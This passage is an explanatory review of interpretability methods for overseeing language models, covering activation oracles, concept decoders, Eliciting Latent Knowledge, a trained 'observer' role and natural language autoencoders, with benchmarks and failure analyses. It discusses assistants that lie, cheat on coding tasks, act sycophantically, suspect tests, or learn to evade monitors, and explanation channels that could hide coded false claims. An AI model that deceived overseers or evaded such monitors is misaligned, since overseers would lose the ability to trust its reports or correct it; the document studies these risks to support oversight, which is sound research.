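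These results are good evidence that an oracle can extract information absent from the text, even from a model that has changed since the oracle was trained. But each model had learned one narrow behaviour, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways. The researchers also wrote two versions of the question for each secret-keeping task and chose between them using a separate set of prompts with known answers.

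### Forcing the answer through a few concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show what in the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, added a step that an overseer can inspect. An encoder scores an activation $a$ against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 highest scores:

$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b\big)$$

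TopK sets all the other scores to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the remaining ones back into a vector. A decoder, a modified copy of the target model, receives $a'$ and the question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

This method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict text instead of rebuilding the activation. The researchers cut web passages into three stretches of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two, the encoder compresses the target model's activations over the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user. On gender and age, two attributes held out of training, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder that reads the whole activation.

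In one case, the target model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the decoder gave legal liability as the reason. Concepts whose labels mentioned liability were active, so an overseer could trace the decoder's answer to them. The labels can be less helpful, as when the target model assumed that a user was male and the relevant concepts included two whose labels described the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

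### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers need questions with known answers to train an oracle, but overseers want to use it on questions they can't already answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines what could go wrong in moving from the first kind of question to the second.

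"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and trick the cameras into still showing it in place. The system's internal state might represent the theft while the people watching see nothing wrong. These people therefore train a second component, a reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply training answers only for situations they understand.

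Training might produce a reporter that translates what the system knows, which the report calls a direct translator. It might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person looking at the screen would believe and says that. Let $k(x)$ be the translator's answer in situation $x$ and $s(x)$ the simulator's. If people judge every training situation in the set $D$ correctly, and the system knows the truth in each of them,

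$$k(x)=s(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in D$$

so both reporters have the same training loss. They disagree only when the cameras are wrong, and those are the cases that matter.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they favour the simulator. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 training situations, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 990. The report considers ways to penalise simulators, such as preferring reporters that are simpler or need less computation, but finds possible cases in which each one fails. The overseer therefore can't tell from good answers on the training questions which reporter they have, though these cases don't show that training would usually produce a simulator.

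An activation oracle could simulate a reader in much the same way. If asked whether the target model suspects a test, it could reconstruct the conversation from the activations and judge for itself whether the conversation looks like a test. Anthropic's account of activation oracles describes a subtler possibility, in which the target model's activations contain several clues that a user is Irish but not the conclusion. An oracle trained to report users' backgrounds might draw that conclusion itself and say that the model thinks the user is Irish. A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake because it can do so little computation.

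### Is the answer from the activations, the text or the oracle?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier evaluations could tell these sources apart. It examined LatentQA decoders and Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into a model that has had no special training. Researchers had tested both on facts such as a country's currency. In these tests, the target model reads a text that mentions the country, and the model reading its activations has to name the currency. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the target model, along with the text but no activations.

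| Reader | Average accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy with Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

So the activations gave no overall advantage on this test. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations (text inversion). An ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstruction again averaged 0.64. This doesn't prove that the decoders work by reconstructing text, but it shows that they could have reached their scores that way.

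A decoder's answers may also come from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of made-up people and asked decoders about those people. When the biographies matched what someone might guess from a name, the LatentQA decoder identified the country of origin 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used invented countries. On the shuffled version, the decoders' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the target model had learned.

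The researchers also tried the reverse, teaching a decoder facts that the target model had never seen. A faithful decoder should have found nothing, but the LatentQA decoder still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so chance explains some of this, but probably not most.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. They gave the target model only "My name is" and a person's name, then asked the oracle about that person. With the full training mixture, oracles for open models averaged about 14%, compared with 5% for untrained ones. Guessing from names can't easily explain the gain, because the shuffling had removed the link between names and facts. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the choice of training mixture made no clear difference for that model.

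The target models themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about these people. But they were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not have held the facts in a form that any method could easily read. In a related test by Li and colleagues, linear probes averaged about 25%. Nobody knows what a perfect method would score, so the oracle's 14% is hard to judge.

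### Trying the oracles on reasoning models

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models on problems closer to those an overseer would face. About half of the oracles' answers to questions about the target model's reasoning were vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is checking its calculation" is hard to disprove and gives an overseer little information. When asked for more detail, the oracles often made it up.

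On three tasks that text inversion couldn't solve, the oracles did no better than chance or only slightly better. In one, the target model had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict the answer from the activations. The oracle kept giving "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

Another task used neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both complete problems and problems missing a key fact. The tokens were identical, so only the activations could differ. The oracle gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. However, the target model's activations may not have represented that anything was missing, in which case the oracle could not have detected it from them.

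The oracles seemed more successful at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course, but across 15 edits to the model's reasoning, every correct change in the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from just before the activations. In one example, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity. The researchers edited its reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead, and took activations from the same tokens, ". Wait,", in both versions. The oracle's answer changed correctly from the identity to the last digit, but the words "units digit" came immediately before those tokens in the edited text.

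The oracle's own knowledge was a problem when the researchers looked for facts that Qwen models suppress, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. An oracle for Qwen starts as a copy of Qwen, so it already has those facts. On some prompts, it revealed more without activations than with them, perhaps because its training had weakened the censorship. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

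Some results were more encouraging. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the text could. It also answered 10 of 15 multiple-choice questions about the reason for a change of course correctly. A model that saw only the text at those tokens answered 7 correctly, but 15 questions are too few for the difference to mean much.

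### Better training questions

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) responds to these failures by starting with changes to the training data. The system-prompt questions often asked for details that the activations may not contain, which rewards an oracle for guessing or staying vague. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the activations on that text. The second part supplies the answer, so researchers don't need to know in advance what the model was about to do.

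They also trained the oracle to predict text written by the target model instead of text from web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength at which they added each activation. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of tests designed to make text inversion less useful. One test checks whether the oracle's answers differ when the activations come from the same tokens in different contexts. In others, the oracle has to name a secret word, the problem's subject or the reason a model is about to change course. Guessing is expected to score zero.

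| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with text written by the target model | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new questions | 0.310 |
| All the changes | 0.435 |

The new questions at first led the oracle to give more false details, because it made more specific claims. As Bauer and colleagues added the other changes, the score for avoiding such errors rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They call the gains in ability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. The benefit of reading several layers is uncertain. The full version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a clear improvement from it, but the conference abstract reports no substantial gain on the tests.

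They also argue that earlier tests underestimated the original oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy is close to chance even when they give "Yes" a higher probability in the cases where it is correct. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but scored 0.83 when Bauer and colleagues ranked cases by the probability of "Yes". The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the low earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues also ranked the cases and got only 0.60. Their test had just 20 prompts, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

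Repeated sampling partly protects an overseer against confabulation. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the agreed answer was right in 94.3% of them. But agreement shows only that the oracle is consistent. An oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would pass the same check, so an overseer can't assume 94.3% accuracy on a different question.

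Giving the oracle more activations also helped. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. With activations from about 20 tokens, it matched a copy of Qwen that had read the full text, and with 50 it did better. This suggests that, on at least some tasks, activations can add to what a model gets from reading the text.

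In an early experiment, however, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as an oracle. They consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. If the result held in general, an oracle could still show which activations contain a piece of information, but it wouldn't be a better monitor than a model that reads the transcript. Oracles they trained for specific detection tasks also matched linear probes but didn't significantly outperform them.

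### Letting the target model answer in another role

An oracle receives only the activations that someone gives it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to provide access to the whole computation. It adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the roles that chat models already have, such as user and assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person, using the same weights and the activations that the assistant computed during the conversation. Its answers are hidden from the assistant, so researchers can reward it only for accuracy and not for being a pleasant assistant.

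The first stage of training used about 50,000 examples. In half, the observer saw a user's message and predicted something about the reply, such as its opening words. Researchers sampled five real replies to establish the answer. In the other half, they gave the assistant a hidden trait through its system prompt, removed that prompt, and asked the observer about the reply. At the same time, they trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before.

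A second stage rewarded the observer for predicting how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. If the observer predicted a probability $p$ and the behaviour occurred at rate $y$ in new samples, the reward was $1-(p-y)^2$. A prediction of 0.5 for a behaviour that occurs 20% of the time would earn 0.91, ignoring a small correction for the number of samples.

The five final tests used different questions. In the sycophancy test, for example, the user gave an opinion, and the assistant then judged whether someone in an anecdote was in the wrong. The observer had to predict whether the verdict would have changed without the user's opinion. As with the professor's hint, the researchers could find the answer by running the prompt with and without the opinion. Other tests covered lying, cheating on coding tasks, and estimates biased by irrelevant values. An average score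 of 0.5 again corresponds to guessing.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest, then asked | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle reading every layer | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked afterwards | 0.776 |

These scores are for immediate answers. When the observer reasoned before answering, the second stage of training raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, which only matched GLM-5.3 under the same conditions. An extra honesty prompt brought the honesty-trained assistant to 0.884, close to the observer. The coding test had only 40 items, so its score is uncertain. The oracle did better than the observer at predicting features of a reply before the assistant wrote it, 0.71 to 0.63, but the oracle's training had included similar predictions.

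To test whether shared weights mattered, the researchers trained two larger models on the observer's examples. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's own computation helps. The size of the gap is less informative, because both models also did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no such training. They may have learned poorly from the examples.

Observer training also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant about its own behaviour, its average score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They couldn't tell whether its behaviour had become more obvious, its self-reports had improved or its activations had become easier to read.

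The training answers all come from the assistant's behaviour, so an observer can earn its reward by predicting that behaviour without reporting anything about the assistant's internal state. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell which of these the observer is doing. An accurate prediction is enough for an overseer who wants to know whether the assistant would have answered differently without a hint. But if the assistant suspects a test and would act the same way regardless, the observer gets no reward for reporting the suspicion.

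Because the assistant and the observer share weights, training that makes the assistant deceptive might also make the observer deceptive. The researchers have not tested the method on models with hidden objectives. They advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, since the assistant could learn to evade them.

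## Can explanations of activations be learned without labelled answers?

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they can find out, so an overseer has to hope that it generalises to other questions. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires no such answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original gives a score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 and trained NLAs for three Claude models.

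Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA passes each activation through a restricted code. The NLA's code is a few short paragraphs of English, which an overseer can read directly, whereas researchers have to label a sparse autoencoder's features.

### From an activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model, which itself stays unchanged. The first half, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The prompt contains a special token, and a program replaces that token's embedding (the vector a model normally looks up for it) with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages without ever receiving the text that the target model was processing.

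The program first rescales the activation to a fixed length, usually much greater than that of a token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbaliser's early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can interpret it. For open models, they suggest a length greater than that of about three quarters of the activations at the layer being read.

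The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt and produces a vector at the final token. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, this vector comes from a model that has just read a description, whereas the original comes from a model partway through some other text. A learned map converts the first kind of vector into the second by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant.

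In one example, the target model, Claude Opus 4.6, was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The description of the activation at the line break predicted a joke about a rabbit, and the model ended its next line with "rabbit". The description also quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

### Measuring the error

Let $h$ be an activation, $z$ a description that the verbaliser $AV$ writes from it, and $AR(z)$ the vector that the reconstructor builds from the description. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors:

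$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

The averages cover activations from a large collection of text and the descriptions the verbaliser might write for each one. The error calculation first scales every activation to length 1. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the reconstructor's output in the released NLAs also has length 1, so an activation's size does not affect the score.

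The same error can be good or bad depending on how much the activations vary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always returning the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and returning the average every time scores 0. In the following invented example, four activations with two entries each have an average of (0.6, 0.6).

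| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error of the reconstruction | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mean | | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.28, or about 0.71, which is typical of a trained NLA. But the last two reconstructions are swapped, and each is further from its original than the average is. So an NLA can score well overall while confusing activations that differ only slightly, and that difference may matter to an overseer.

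### The warm start

Joint training is unstable if both halves begin as plain copies of the target model. The verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a token embedding, so it produces nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training, called the warm start.

For this stage, the researchers cut passages off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. They then show Claude Opus 4.5 the passage and ask for the four or five features that a language model would find most useful for predicting what comes next. The prompt tells Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". One passage about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary noted that the name "Joseon" had to be completed, that the chronicle's style was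 formal and that an account of a cabinet meeting was likely to follow. The verbaliser learns to write such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are unchecked guesses. They give the verbaliser a style of short, single-topic paragraphs that persists through later training. They may also give it Claude's assumptions about how language models think. To limit this, the researchers took about 95% of the training text from material like that used to train text predictors and the rest from conversations, because ordinary text has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might try to guess. The researchers did not study the remaining biases carefully.

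*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether later training removes a bias planted in the warm start, using Qwen2.5-7B as the target model. In one experiment, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbaliser learned to add this sentence to its descriptions, but stopped within 100 of the 780 steps of joint training. In another, Claude used metaphors to work a love of Carthage into its summaries. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

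These biases were easy to remove because they were the same for every activation. They gave the reconstructor no information and used up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. A bias that varies with the text could survive. Suppose that whenever a passage looked staged, Claude wrote in its summary that the model suspected a test. The reconstructor could use that phrase as a sign that the passage looks staged, so training could preserve it whether or not the target model suspects anything. In the same post, a warm start on deliberately false summaries led to a final FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for ordinary summaries, so joint training can reach a similar score from a very poor starting point.

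### Training both halves together

At each training step after the warm start, the verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations. Both halves then learn from these descriptions in different ways.

The reconstructor can be trained by regression alone. Its input is a description and its target output is the original activation, so the derivatives of the error show whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce it.

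The verbaliser's weights affect the error only through the words it writes. A small change in them alters the probability of each word, but the words in a particular description either stay the same or change abruptly. The researchers therefore can't trace the error back through the text as they would through an ordinary network. Instead, they use reinforcement learning, with a reward $r$ that is higher when the error is lower. If $\phi$ stands for the verbaliser's weights, then for a given activation and a fixed reconstructor

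$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\big[r\,\nabla_\phi\log AV_\phi(z\mid h)\big]$$

The right-hand side requires only the reward and the probability of each description. The method raises the probability of descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

For the open models, the researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the reward is the negative of the error. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely, with little change to the other two.

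The actual reward was the negative logarithm of the error, so halving a small error raises the reward as much as halving a large one. Informal experiments suggest that dropping the logarithm slows training but produces better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

Nothing in the reward requires the descriptions to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the warm-started verbaliser. The verbaliser's training maximises

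$$\mathbb E[r]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(AV_\phi\,\Vert\,AV_{\text{init}}\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbaliser's probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A string of meaningless tokens might help the reconstructor, but the warm-started verbaliser would almost never write it, so the penalty would be large. The penalty keeps the text fluent, although writing quality still declined steadily over training.

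The verbaliser could also earn a high reward by copying out the target model's input. It cannot copy the whole input, because descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts, but some descriptions do quote parts of it.

### How well the training works

The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, adding another 0.1 takes 9,000 more steps.

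Others have trained NLAs on open models. *VERS* (2026) includes one for Qwen3-1.7B, and ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* describes one for a much larger model from the same family.

| Target model | Source | FVE after the warm start | FVE after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | ceselder | 0.53 | About 0.78 |
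| Qwen2.5-7B | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | *VERS* | 0.50 | 0.63 |

kitft reports a higher final score of 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, measured on training data. This NLA learned from five times as many documents, which is probably the more important difference. The method works on models of very different sizes, but the scores can't be used to rank the NLAs because the target models, layers and texts differ.

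A better reconstruction is useful to an overseer only if the description also becomes more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether it does, using five tasks in which they knew something the activation probably encoded. The tasks involved, among other things, classification, user traits such as gender or occupation, and answers that a model gave out of ethical concern. All three Claude NLAs improved on the tasks during training, but some gains were small. For example, Opus 4.6's classification score rose from 83% after the warm start to 86%. The activation may not have held the missing information, or the NLA may have been unable to put it into words.

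The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. This is another reason not to use FVE to compare NLAs for different models. The researchers expect that a language model with access to the full input would score highly on every task. The tests therefore show that descriptions improve during training, but not that they give an overseer more information than the transcript does.

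Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, joint training took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 graphics processors each, or 24 processor-days, in addition to the warm start. Researchers may not have to repeat this for every version of a model. The Claude NLAs appeared to work on closely related versions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

Reading activations also takes a lot of computation. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, so an overseer has to choose which positions to read and may miss the one that matters.

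### Chalnev's version

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, by Slava Chalnev, describes a closely related method developed independently at about the same time. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. The name comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. Chalnev trained a decoder to turn activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B into text, and an encoder to turn the text back into activations. Training used GRPO, with four descriptions per activation and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

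For its warm start, the decoder instead learned from about 50,000 examples of the kind used for activation oracles, with questions about a model's behaviour or the tokens around an activation. These examples did not require one model to infer what another was representing. Even so, the decoder's descriptions often included guesses about the surrounding text. Given a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles, apparently recovering the kind of event but not the details.

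The cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations was around 0.8, which is not comparable to an FVE of 0.8. For two vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2=2-2\cos(h,\hat h)$$

so a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. The variance of vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1, so the corresponding FVE is at most 0.6.

Chalnev also tested how much a reader could learn from the descriptions. GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions using the description of a text's last activation, and a linear probe answered the same questions using the activation itself.

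| Question | Linear probe | Decoder's description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe did better every time, as expected, since it was trained on labels for each question. The result for language is close to chance, probably because the decoder's training text was all in English. Adding other languages to that text raised the result to 78.5%. A description can therefore leave out something as basic as the language of a text, even when a probe identifies it almost perfectly.

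### Limits of the design

An NLA reads one activation at a time, from the layer on which it was trained, so its description may omit information at other layers or positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. For a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property, descriptions from an NLA at that depth included particular habits but not the idea that linked them. The idea did appear in descriptions from an NLA just before the midpoint. The later layer may not contain the idea, since earlier work with sparse autoencoders hadn't found it there either.

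*Exploring Generalization in NLA's* applied one verbaliser to all 28 layers of a model. The readings were worse at layers other than the one it was trained on, and correcting for activation size made almost no difference. They still beat a random baseline at every layer, and a shuffled baseline at all but the first two and the last. The post concludes that a few verbalisers spread across the network could cover all its layers, which would take less training than one per layer. However, readings that beat chance aren't necessarily good enough to rely on.

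A model may also be unable to put some of what an activation encodes into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who regard this concern as speculative, give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. However, an NLA might read information that a linear probe or sparse autoencoder could miss because it isn't stored along a single direction.

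Like an oracle, the verbaliser can draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. In Chalnev's example, a decoder that recovers enough of a half-finished calculation could finish it while writing the description, and an overseer would think the target model had already finished it. The description doesn't show which part of the activation led to a particular claim.

### Descriptions compared with answers to questions

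An overseer can ask an oracle whether a model suspects it is being tested, but the question itself suggests an answer. The oracle might say "yes" because that is plausible, without finding anything in the activation. An NLA's verbaliser receives the same prompt every time, so if it mentions a test, the idea didn't come from the overseer's question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted claims. The verbaliser's descriptions also led them to an explanation they might not have thought to ask about. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the answer began.

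The disadvantage is that a description may leave out what the overseer wants to know. Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" in 60% of cases where a model suspects a test and 30% of cases where it doesn't, while an NLA mentions a test in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. The oracle's "yes" is then twice as likely when the model suspects a test as when it doesn't, and the NLA's mention is 20 times as likely. But the overseer learns very little when the NLA doesn't mention a test, because that happens in 80% of cases where the model suspects one and 99% of cases where it doesn't.

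The loss function only weakly rewards the verbaliser for mentioning small parts of an activation. If a suspicion accounts for 1% of the variance and is unrelated to everything else in the description, leaving it out lowers the FVE by about 0.01 at most. Describing the text's subject or last word may raise the FVE far more.

In Chalnev's arithmetic test, the decoder's descriptions left out information that the activations contained. The target model was given expressions such as "4 * 7 =", and the decoder described the activation at the end of each one. Its descriptions gave the exact answer for 46% of problems with one-digit answers and for none with two- or three-digit answers. Most just contained common numbers such as 5, 10 and 12. A linear probe identified the first digit of every two-digit answer from the same activations, so they contained at least that much of the answer.

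Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches by training a verbaliser to answer questions. They took the Opus 4.6 verbaliser at four stages of its training and fine-tuned each version on the question-and-answer data from Pan and colleagues' LatentQA. All four did better than an ordinary copy of Opus with the same fine-tuning, so learning to describe activations helps a model answer questions about them. But more joint training didn't always help, and sometimes the version with only the warm start did best.

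A simpler preparation, training a model to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation, was often about as good and required fewer resources. But it sometimes failed badly. In one test, oracles trained on two or three million such examples produced attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answering the questions.

The new oracles also had two familiar weaknesses. Rewording a question could change their scores by 10% in either direction, and they could invent explanations. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle explained the target model's answer with a made-up story about a memorable brand name. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* had reported similar inventions when researchers pressed oracles for detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these errors harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can fit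 a false answer to the question. They conclude that an NLA isn't currently the most practical starting point for an oracle, although their small, narrow set of training questions probably worsened both weaknesses.

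## Does rebuilding the activation show that an explanation is true?

An NLA's score measures how closely the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from its description. Anthropic uses this score to judge descriptions because nobody can check a description directly without already knowing what the activation encodes.

If an NLA's descriptions had nothing to do with the activations, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average activation every time, which gives an FVE of 0. So if the NLA gets an FVE of 0.7 on activations it wasn't trained on, its descriptions must carry a lot of information about them.

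However, the information may not be in the claims a person takes from the text. The reconstructor might get nearly all of it from one accurate sentence and make no use of four invented ones. The verbaliser could also use false statements as signals, if the reconstructor has learned what each one stands for.

### What the NLA researchers checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden signals by altering the descriptions and measuring how well the reconstructor could still rebuild the activation. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. If the descriptions had carried a code that relied on exact words or their order, the FVE would have fallen much further. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but both changes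 also remove information.

These tests can't rule out a code in which one claim stands for another. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the text is about a dog" whenever the text was about a cat. Translating the explanation into French would preserve the false claim, and a reconstructor that had learned the code could still rebuild the right activation.

The researchers also measured confabulation, meaning fluent claims that are untrue of the target model or its input. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the claims about that text and judge each one. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, gives the rates.

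| Kind of claim | Example | Share judged true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | It mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Denamganaï reports that on another test, WorkspaceBench, nearly every NLA reading contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

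During training, the FVE about doubled from its level after the warm start, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. If better reconstruction required truer descriptions, the rate should have fallen. It didn't rise either, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it less likely that joint training directly encourages confabulation.

In one study, researchers used a verbaliser to describe the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, then checked whether each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Part of the reason may be that themes recur more often than details and are more accurate anyway. A verbaliser could also repeat the same wrong guess, because neighbouring activations are similar.

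The reconstructor gives some indication of which claims are true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results for individual texts were noisy, so an overseer who deleted a single claim and saw the error rise would have only weak evidence that the claim was true.

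### The same score with different meanings

Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will read the descriptions correctly. An NLA with accurate descriptions could be changed so that its verbaliser swaps the words "trademark" and "copyright", and its reconstructor swaps them back before doing anything else. The reconstructor would then work from the same text as before, so it would rebuild the same activation and get the same score. But if a user asked about trademarks, a person reading the description would think the question was about copyright.

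The same trick works for any relabelling $\sigma$ that replaces each possible text with a different one, as long as no two texts end up the same. If $AR\circ AV$ means running the verbaliser and then the reconstructor,

$$(AR\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ AV)=AR\circ AV$$

The left side is the relabelled NLA and the right side is the original. A reconstruction score depends only on the pair's input and output, so it must be the same for both. But what a person learns from the text depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ swaps every true claim for a similar false one, the person will believe the false claims. If it scrambles all the texts at random, the person learns no more than they would from a text unrelated to the activation.

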